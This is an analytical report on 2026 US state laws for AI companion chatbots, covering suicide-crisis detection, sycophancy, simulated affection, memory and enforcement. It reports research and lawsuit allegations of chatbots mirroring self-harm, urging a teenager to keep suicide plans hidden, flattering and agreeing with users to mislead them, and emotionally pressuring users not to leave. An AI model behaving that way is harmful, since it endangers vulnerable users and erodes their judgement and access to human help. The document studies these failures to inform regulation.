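The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) does the most for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. A February draft would have required the chatbot to repeat the referral until they stopped. The final law instead leaves the next step to clinical expertise. That is probably an improvement, because repeating a phone number is unlikely to help someone who has already ignored it several times. The non-profit behind Oregon's YouthLine championed the bill, according to Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*. It brought experience of crisis work, and it also runs a service to which the law lets operators refer users.

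Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Several states extend the protocol to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence against others.

SB 1119 applies its strongest duty when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, a phrase the law does not define. An operator that alerts a parent must tell the child it is doing so, and it must warn children with linked accounts beforehand that this could happen. Alerting a parent is one of two options under the law, but a California Senate press release lists it as a requirement, so some parents may expect a warning that the law doesn't guarantee.

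Another California bill was more detailed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it defined a "credible crisis expression", which an operator would identify from context and not from keywords alone. It also defined a "crisis interruption pause", during which the chatbot stops replying to break the user's rumination and encourage contact with a person. A human moderator, a role the bill also defined, decides what happens next. The moderator matters most, because a pause with nobody available could leave an isolated user with no one to talk to.

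### Why most of the people flagged are not at risk

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that share of users is at risk, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Those two error rates are assumptions, chosen to represent a fairly good detector. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

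| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the people flagged (1,350 out of 11,335) are at risk. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of users who are not at risk, but they outnumber at-risk users by more than 600 to 1, so that 1% amounts to 9,985 people.

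This is also why a single accuracy figure means little. According to OpenAI documentation cited in the Raines' complaint, the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In the example above, a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.85% of users correctly.

A detector whose flags are correct 12% of the time is good enough for displaying a hotline number. About 10,000 people would see a message they don't need, but most would lose only a few seconds, so operators can set a low threshold for displaying it.

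The same detector would be a poor basis for contacting families. Of every 100 parents alerted, 88 would get a false alarm. Some of their children would stop confiding in the chatbot, or in their parents, and a few would face a violent parent who now knew what they had written. Sending the police would be riskier, since encounters between American police and people in mental distress have sometimes ended in injury or death.

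Limiting alerts to imminent threats, as SB 1119 does, affects fewer families but makes detection harder, because imminent danger is rarer. If 0.01% of users were in imminent danger and the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

A human reviewer who reads the whole conversation can remove many of the false alarms, but only if there are few enough flagged conversations to read. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At that size, the detector in the table would flag roughly nine million people a week, and if each case took five minutes, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. An operator would have to set a much higher threshold for human review than for showing the hotline message, so the review would miss more suicidal users.

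Trained professionals also find this judgement difficult. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. The great majority of patients judged to be at low risk survive, so the figure doesn't show that most such judgements are wrong. But a system that acts only on high-risk cases will miss many of the deaths it was meant to prevent.

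The case for alerting parents is strongest when the evidence has built up over weeks, a reviewer has read it, and the parent has already linked an account. Calling the police should be a last resort, for when someone appears to be in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them. SB 1119's exception for alerts that could endanger the child is also important, though an operator often can't know what the child's home is like.

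### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post published the day the Raines sued, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in a long conversation. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

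This happens partly because the whole conversation shapes each reply. After 300 messages, the conversation may consist mostly of the user's despair and the chatbot's sympathetic answers, so the most likely next reply is another sympathetic answer. Training offers limited protection because human raters mostly judge short exchanges. If the conversation exceeds the context window, the software may also cut the message in which the user first mentioned suicide.

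A classifier that scores each message separately can also miss warning signs that depend on earlier messages. It gives "I'm so tired of all this" a low score even if the same person disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before. Operators can instead run the classifier over the whole conversation, or keep a short summary of earlier warning signs in the context window.

SB 1119 is unusual in addressing this problem directly. An operator that wants to give 16- and 17-year-olds persistent memory by default must have effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening. These controls can include limits on long conversations. The default one-hour session limit should also help, though a distressed teenager can write a lot in an hour.

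Role-play makes suicidal intent harder to detect, even in a short conversation. On a companion app, the user and the chatbot may both be writing as characters, and characters who want to die are common in fiction, so a sincere statement can look like dialogue. If an operator treats every sad scene as a crisis, users will learn to ignore the warnings, but if it exempts fiction, it will miss people who find it easier to talk about themselves through a character. One reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to leave the story briefly and ask whether the user is describing real feelings.

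In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika in its boyfriend and girlfriend modes. They had a language model play nine people with problems such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and collected 1,674 exchanges across 25 scenarios. They classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful, and 56.2% when characters with post-traumatic stress talked about substance use. Replika often mirrored statements about self-harm or treated them as normal when it should have directed the user elsewhere, and it almost never expressed disapproval.

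Because the researchers designed the scenarios to be risky, ordinary users would see harmful replies less often. But the result suggests that a warm, agreeable persona can itself interfere with a crisis protocol, since helping a suicidal person sometimes requires disagreeing with them.

### What the Raine filings show about referrals

The Raines' amended complaint contains the most detailed public account of what a detection system flagged in a real case. The family's lawyers say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. According to the complaint, the systems never stopped a conversation.

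The lawyers also say that an image Adam uploaded in his final conversation scored 0% for self-harm, although months of earlier messages had made its meaning clear. If their numbers are right, OpenAI could have found Adam's case from the pattern of his messages, but might have missed the most urgent moment by scoring the image on its own.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. The family's lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability.

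Both sides' numbers could be accurate. A chatbot can give someone a hotline number a hundred times and give harmful replies at other times, and according to the complaint, there were more than 650 messages a day by the end. Only the sealed transcripts can show how the referrals relate to the flagged messages.

SB 243's referral rule would probably have changed little, because by OpenAI's count ChatGPT was already doing what the rule requires. Oregon's law, which includes a duty to intervene further, fits the facts much better. But it uses the same narrow definition of a companion as Hawaii's and Georgia's, so it is uncertain whether it covers ChatGPT.

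Under SB 1119, the 23 messages with scores above 90% would have given OpenAI good reason to find a credible threat. It could then have alerted Adam's parents if they had linked an account, but linking was not yet possible in April 2025. It could also have complied by offering a direct connection to 988, which Adam might have ignored as he had ignored 100 earlier referrals.

The rules about the chatbot's own replies are more relevant to the family's allegations. According to the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing such content, and SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from sharing safety concerns with an adult. If the allegation is true, a chatbot following those rules would have encouraged him to tell his family,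 though nobody can say whether that would have saved him.

### From single questions to whole conversations

Until recently, researchers usually tested a chatbot by sending it one alarming question and grading the answer. The best-known study of this kind, from the RAND Corporation, appeared on the day the Raines sued (Fortune, 2025). Ryan McBain and colleagues sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 30 questions about suicide with different levels of risk. The chatbots consistently avoided answering the riskiest questions directly, but their answers to the less risky questions did not become more cautious as the risk rose.

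Companies have since replaced the models in that study, and its method had limits. The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, which includes results for GPT-4o, the older model Adam used. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o handled 100% of single prompts correctly but only 73.5% of multi-turn conversations, so the single-prompt result alone could have misled legislators into thinking the problem was solved.

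In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 longer conversations with chatbots from eight companies. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined the chatbot's referral up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history. The first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource.

Once the user refused outside help, the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the 10 refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. For OpenAI's two pairs, persistence fell by about half.

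The researchers recognise that persistence alone is a poor measure of quality. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. More worryingly, chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, whereas crisis training for laypeople aims to connect the person with somebody else.

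The researchers tested the models directly, without the hidden instructions and filters that an operator would add. Since the state laws mostly regulate those additions, the test is better evidence about the models than about any operator's compliance. The simulated user also refused in the same words each time, whereas a real person might explain or give in.

Peart and colleagues studied users who never mention suicide openly. They worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as a reply to a friend or a recipe for the food in the cupboard, and also mentions five worrying details. The researchers either put all five in the twenty-first message or spread them across the conversation. The support workers decided what a good response would be, ranging from gently suggesting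 support to pausing the task.

| Models | Met the standard, details together | Met the standard, details spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The content was the same in both versions, so the large drop for the first four models came from how the user disclosed it. The Claude results show that developers can avoid most of the drop, though even the best model fell short in 13% of the spread-out conversations. Three support workers are a small panel, and clinicians often disagree about which replies are good. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot replies and their ratings agreed poorly.

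These conversations also mostly fall outside the laws, because California's and New York's protocols apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the researchers wrote each detail so that it would not indicate a crisis on its own. Legislators could extend the duty to weaker signs, but the detector would flag far more people who were only having a bad week. A kind question from the chatbot would suit weak signs better than an alert.

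OpenAI has reported progress on the same problem. In October 2025 it said its updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 it announced updates for recognising risk that emerges over time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reported a 39% improvement for GPT-5.5 Instant in cases of suicide and self-harm. Peart and colleagues found much worse results for GPT-5.5, but they tested subtler signs and applied a different standard. Outside auditors would need access to OpenAI's test conversations to determine which figures better describe users' experience.

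Newer tests could help with that. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) keeps a scenario fixed while varying how openly a simulated teenager discloses a problem and how they respond when the chatbot suggests outside help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulates 20-turn crises and grades every reply on whether it recognises the risk. SB 1119 requires operators to cite the public benchmarks they consulted for their risk assessments, which gives them a reason to use tests like these.

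### Whether people use the hotline, and whether it helps

A referral often doesn't lead to help, though the laws are written as if it does. Nepal and colleagues summarise earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line information while searching online about suicide went on to call. Many patients discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards seeking it but haven't, on average, made them more likely to do so. People with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to accept help.

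There is some evidence that crisis lines help the people who call them. In 2007, Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported on 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres. The callers became less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall over the following weeks. But some would have felt better anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. Only about a third of the callers took part in the follow-up. The callers had also decided to ring for themselves, and people who call because a chatbot suggested it may respond differently.

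A referral is still worth requiring because it costs almost nothing and, with so many users, even a small share can be many people. If 1% of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent called a crisis line in a given week, that would be 12,000 calls. Crisis lines would need staff to answer them, and none of the four laws in the table above funds that.

Chatbots could also make better referrals. In Nepal and colleagues' test, only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help after a refusal asked what was stopping them. The obstacles are often practical. Peart and colleagues cite a survey in which 19% of American adults who had used AI for health information said they could not afford to see a provider, and a British survey in which 24% of people who used chatbots for their mental health mentioned long waits. Someone worried about cost may not know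 that 988 is free, and someone afraid to speak aloud may not know that it accepts texts. SB 1119's direct connection to a crisis line saves the user from having to dial, but it won't help much if they are mainly worried about who will find out.

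## Limits on flattery, simulated affection and memory

California, New York and Connecticut now limit how much a chatbot may flatter a child and whether it may profess affection. California and New York also limit what it may remember. Experiments suggest that the main danger of sycophancy is agreement, which can make people more confident in a mistaken belief even without praise. California's final wording mostly covers praise. New York's also covers agreement, but is so broad that it may stop a chatbot from telling a teenager which of two essay titles is better.

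### How training rewards agreement

Chatbots learn to agree with users because developers train them on ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Dohnány and colleagues call this a proxy failure because developers use the ratings as a substitute for users' long-term interests, which they cannot easily measure.

Most developers combine several scores, and the weight on each affects which kinds of replies training makes more common. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 90% of the total and user approval for the rest, the frank reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If accuracy counts for only 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

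According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

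The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it released the update.

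OpenAI was describing its own mistake, so its account is good evidence that a change in rewards can make a chatbot sycophantic for millions of people at once. It explains less about the lawsuits, because the update lasted only a few days and Adam Raine had died two weeks before its release. The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o more generally, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the model's sycophancy for some time.

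### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues, whose *Science* paper California's legislators read about, tested chatbot agreement in live conversations. They described the method in a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Each participant chose a scenario that resembled something in their own life, told a chatbot their side of the story and continued the conversation for eight exchanges. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to answer like someone who "views the user's actions as reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

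People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to reconcile and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted it more and considered it less biased, so users may not notice the problem themselves. The chatbot's instructions were to endorse what people had done, which it could do without complimenting them.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Such a person updates beliefs by Bayes' rule:

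new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true

Updating beliefs on evidence works if the evidence comes from the world, but a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit what the user has just said. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two", when the real rule is "any even numbers". The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both. If 50 sequences fit the narrow rule and 5,000 fit the broad one, a random example of the narrow rule is 100 times more likely to be 8-10-12 than a random example of the broad one. If the user treats the sequence as a random example of the real rule, their odds in favour of the wrong answer rise a hundredfold, even though the user has learned nothing about the real rule, because the chatbot chose the example to match the guess.

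Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 adults, who had three rounds to find that rule with GPT-5.1's help. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each round.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the real rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
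| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot was about as misleading as one told to confirm every guess. In a fifth group, where the chatbot enthusiastically praised participants' thinking, 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to explain the default group's poor results.

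The number game is an artificial task with nothing at stake, and people may hold on to beliefs about their families or politics for other reasons. More participants dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected that figure. Still, the experiment isolates a way a chatbot can mislead people while telling them only true things.

### Keeping people from leaving

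A company can also reward engagement directly by scoring replies higher when users keep talking afterward. This can make a model clingy even if nobody tells it to be, because a plea for the user to stay scores higher than a plain goodbye if it prolongs the conversation.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when users leave. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a prewritten goodbye and classified the app's answer. Five of the apps gave manipulative answers, at rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming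 to be hurt and describing a physical attempt to stop the user.

The researchers simulated the users, although the paper's abstract describes these as "real farewells". The audit also cannot show that the companies trained their chatbots to pressure users to stay. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters. A melodramatic character may plead with users because its author wrote it that way, or because the model learned from fiction in which lovers plead.

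In a separate experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. After a polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and left within 16 seconds. When the chatbot instead wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline claim is that manipulation increased engagement up to 14 times, but that multiple is large because people did so little after an ordinary goodbye.

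People stayed because they were curious about what the chatbot would say or annoyed by it, not because they were enjoying themselves. Many stayed to be polite, and some reassured the chatbot while repeating that they had to go. In a later experiment, participants who saw such tactics were more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured only the length of conversations could therefore end up training its chatbot to drive customers away.

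### Memory and the feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a user's suspicions and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. Memory could extend this loop from one conversation to several days. Suppose a man complains on Monday that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the software saves "colleagues are hostile". On Thursday he asks about an ordinary email from one of them. The chatbot uses the saved note to interpret the email, and he may mistake its answer for a fresh opinion.

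Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk, because they often form confident beliefs from little evidence. Their simulated chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, so the simulation could not test the effect of such memory. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory mostly made no difference to users. A limit on memory is therefore a precaution based on a plausible mechanism, and it cannot stop a feedback loop that develops within one long conversation.

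### What the three laws forbid

As of June 2026, SB 1119 would still have required measures against "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill defined "sycophantic" as "validating of a user's preferences or desires" with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. A reply was excessively sycophantic if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice.

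Legislators then dropped both definitions. The signed text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This wording is easier to apply because nobody has to prove how a reply affected engagement or autonomy. But a chatbot can confirm a child's false belief without praising the child, and that kind of confirmation caused the harm in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Batista and Griffiths.

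New York's second law prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. The table compares the New York State Senate's list of these features with the closest rules in SB 1119.

| New York prohibits | Closest rule in California |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, conscious, sentient or capable of emotion |
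| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | No claims of special understanding based on a unique relationship |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | None for opinions; no requests for spending to maintain the relationship |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No disproportionate praise or flattery |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | None |
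| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Regular notices that it is AI |
| Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general specifies | None |
| Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Similar |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | No discouraging a child from confiding in an adult; no advice on hiding use |
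| Putting engagement ahead of safety measures | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
| Sexually explicit content | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

New York's law defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy". The usual meaning of sycophancy includes agreement, so the ban probably covers the behaviour that California's wording misses. But the list also covers much that is harmless. For example, a chatbot that plays a waiter so a student can practise French is a fictional human character, and one that introduces itself as a maths tutor implies a professional relationship.

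Both states' rules would cover a companion chatbot that begs a child to stay by saying it needs her. It is less clear whether they cover the tactic that worked best in the goodbye experiment, promising to say one more thing. That promise isn't flattery or much of an emotional appeal, but a California court might decide that it discourages the child from taking a break.

Connecticut's approach changed before enactment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (May 2026) described a ban on giving minors a companion chatbot if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot could, among other things, engage in romantic interaction or put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. California's vetoed AB 1064 had used much the same test.

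The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead allows operators to offer companions to minors if they take preventive measures "that meet or exceed industry standards". (In September, Tobey and colleagues still described a foreseeability test for mental health services.) The enacted law also covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, whereas the definition in DLA Piper's alert covered almost any conversational AI.

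According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, the conduct operators must prevent includes romantic interactions and manipulative ways of prolonging use, such as fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence". This provision is probably the best fit for chatbots that plead with users not to leave. Under an industry standard, however, an operator could argue that some pleading is normal if most companion apps do it. The state could cite Flourish as evidence that it is avoidable.

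### One reply under two laws

Suppose a 15-year-old mentions her father to a chatbot, and a week later tells it that she has quit the drama club because two friends laughed during her audition. It replies: "You were right to leave. You're more talented than any of them. I missed you today, and nobody understands you the way I do. Are you still upset with your dad?"

| Part of the reply | California, SB 1119 | New York, second law |
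|---|---|---|
| "You were right to leave." | Probably allowed, as agreement without praise | Possibly sycophancy |
| "You're more talented than any of them." | Probably disproportionate, since the chatbot has no evidence of her talent | Flattery |
| "I missed you today" | Covered, as a claim to have emotions | Covered, as suggesting human emotions |
| "nobody understands you the way I do" | Covered, as a claim of special understanding | Covered, as implying a personal relationship |
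| "Are you still upset with your dad?" | Allowed if a parent has switched memory on | Covered twice, as old personal information and as an unprompted question about emotions |

California requires only reasonable measures, so one bad reply would not prove a violation there. New York's law has no similar defence, but it describes the prohibited features as "design features" that generate certain outputs, so an operator might argue that a rare bad reply is not part of the design. The attorney general could respond that the definition applies "at any point" in an interaction.

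The reply's opening sentence is the most questionable on the evidence. The chatbot has heard only one side of the story and endorsed a decision the girl may regret. A better reply would acknowledge that being laughed at hurts, point out that the friends might have been laughing at something else, and suggest asking one of them. California would allow this reply. New York probably would too, because the remark about hurt responds directly to what she wrote.

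### What a chatbot may remember

California defines persistent memory as the use of earlier conversations in future ones, but exempts information needed to keep a child safe or to apply preferences such as educational settings. A chatbot could therefore retain the fact that a child mentioned suicide the night before, or that the child wanted lessons in large print.

For users aged 16 and 17, saved conversations that they can reopen do not count as memory unless the operator uses them to build a lasting profile. The law makes this exception only for that age group, so a 14-year-old may need a parent's permission to continue yesterday's chat. An operator needs safeguards before giving older teenagers full memory by default, and these can include controls that keep memory from reviving conversations on topics the operator considers high-risk. Such controls address the feedback loop more precisely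 than switching memory off, because they target the subjects on which a loop could do the most harm.

New York's version has no exception for safety. Within the same session, a chatbot may use what a minor disclosed up to 12 hours earlier. It may not use health or personal information from an earlier session, even one that ended ten minutes ago. Read strictly, the rule would prevent the chatbot from connecting a vague message tonight with a mention of suicide last night. An operator could run a separate safety program that stores such warning signs and argue that the program is not a companion feature. The attorney general should clarify by regulation whether this is allowed.

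The rule on unprompted emotional questions creates a similar problem. In the study by Peart and colleagues, support workers recommended a gentle response when someone asking for everyday help mentioned worrying details in passing. If a girl asks for a recipe and mentions that she has hardly eaten all week, a chatbot that asks how she is feeling may go beyond "a direct response to a user prompt".

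### Sexual and romantic chat

California's first law, SB 243, restricts sexual content only narrowly. When operators know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from showing the minor sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. Much of the sexual material described in the lawsuits against Character.AI was written role-play, which may fit neither category.

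SB 1119 closes most of this gap. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against engaging a child in "obscene matter" or sexual abuse material, against depicting the child or anyone else in it, and against sexual deepfakes. US law defines obscenity narrowly, excluding sexual writing with serious literary or scientific value. But operators must also prevent a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", which would cover many conversations long before they became obscene.

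The California State Senate's press release describes this as a rule against romantic role-play. The text is slightly narrower. It concerns romantic interest in the child, so a chatbot could still help a 16-year-old write a love story about two other characters.

New York's law prohibits outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate" sexually explicit conduct, which clearly includes text. It has no separate ban on romance, but it forbids implying a personal relationship or human emotions, and a chatbot girlfriend would have to do both. Unlike SB 1119, it doesn't expressly protect age-appropriate information about abuse and other unsafe situations, so a cautious operator might block a teenager trying to describe an assault. Regulations could fix this without weakening the ban on sexual role-play.

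### How an operator could comply

The most thorough solution is to change the training. A developer could give user approval less weight, or have raters reward polite disagreement. But this usually changes the model for adults as well, and an operator that rents its model cannot retrain it. Training for one trait can also affect another. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic made them more likely to validate false beliefs and promote conspiracy theories.

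Changing the model's hidden instructions is much faster, as OpenAI found in April 2025. An operator can tell the model not to claim feelings, not to plead when a child leaves, and to mention other explanations when the child describes a quarrel. Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, so most operators would add a filter that checks each reply before the child sees it.

A filter can usually recognise "I love you" and sexual content from the reply alone, but to recognise flattery it must also process what the child wrote, and perhaps the poem or essay she is asking about. Suppose a large chatbot sends minors 10 million replies a day, 1% of them flattering. A filter that catches 99% of the flattering replies would still miss 1,000 a day. That might well satisfy California's standard of reasonable measures, but in New York it could mean 1,000 violations a day.

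Switching memory off for minors is the simplest change, since the operator would not have to separate personal facts from other facts or track how old each fact is. It would meet both states' requirements, although only California lets parents turn memory back on.

Some operators will exclude minors instead. A company that sells mostly to adults may decide that its teenage users are not worth the risk. DLA Piper warned that the Connecticut bill could amount to a ban on chatbots for under-18s. That warning now applies better to New York, where operators must remove opinions, flattery and unprompted emotional questions from every reply to a minor.

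### Whether anyone can measure sycophancy

Researchers can measure some kinds of sycophancy well, most easily when a question has a correct answer. In a 2025 benchmark cited by Batista and Griffiths, Fanous and colleagues asked models mathematical and medical questions and then disagreed with their answers. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. In a study by Wang and colleagues, also from 2025, stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

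Developers have since replaced many of those models, so the percentages may no longer describe what people use. The same benchmark gives 58.2% or 14.7% depending on the definition, so a regulator would have to choose between the definitions before setting a maximum rate.

Personal conversations rarely have a correct answer, but a tester can ask the same question from opposite sides. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and then asking the same about films getting shorter. A chatbot that agrees both times is following the user. A tester could also describe a quarrel once from each person's side. To measure flattery, the tester could submit an essay as their own work and then as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

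These tests compare many replies, so they suit California's law. An auditor could run several hundred pairs and check whether the operator's measures reduced the gap. The tests are much less useful for judging a single reply, because a compliment that looks excessive may be deserved, and agreement is often correct. Batista and Griffiths point out that in creative work a chatbot should often follow the user's ideas.

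Tests can also miss the kind of sycophancy that matters. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its release process, but GPT-5.1, a later model, still gave people examples that confirmed their guesses. A test that checks only for compliments or changed answers would not have detected this. If California's auditors measure only praise because that is what the law mentions, operators will have little reason to fix other kinds of sycophancy.

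### What young users could lose

Some people have told researchers that chatbots made them happier, gave them advice without judging them or eased their suicidal thoughts. A rule that makes chatbots colder could reduce those benefits, though the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the average loss would be small, at least for adults.

California's rules would still allow chatbots to show most kinds of warmth, since a chatbot can be patient, kind and encouraging without claiming to miss anyone. But operators must take measures against "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support", and a nervous company might read this too broadly and have its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings at all. The law does not require that, and a child who gets a refusal may not go to an adult instead.

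The memory limits have a more certain drawback. A teenager whose parents are divorcing would have to explain the situation again each evening. Some would find that tiresome and talk to a friend instead, which is presumably what legislators hope, but others have no friend they could talk to. California lets parents decide, which helps only if the teenager is willing to ask them and they have linked an account.

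Sudden changes can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which users described something like grief after Replika removed erotic role-play. New York's law has no transition for existing users, so a 17-year-old who has confided in the same character for a year may find in January that it no longer remembers her or professes any affection. Operators could tell young users several weeks beforehand what will change and why, and let them save their old conversations.

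## Enforcement, audits and challenges in court

State officials can seek up to $25,000 per violation in New York and up to $15,000 per affected child in California. California and Oregon also let injured users sue. From 2027, operators in California must produce reports, risk assessments and audits, which will show more about compliance than about whether users are safer. Courts could strike down the laws. In 2011 the Supreme Court overturned a California law on violent video games partly because the evidence of harm was too weak, and the evidence on chatbots has some of the same gaps.

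### Who can sue, and for how much

| Law | Who can sue | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, second law | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone a violation has injured | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Injured users | At least $1,000 per violation |
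| California, SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
| California, SB 1119 | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent | Actual damages |

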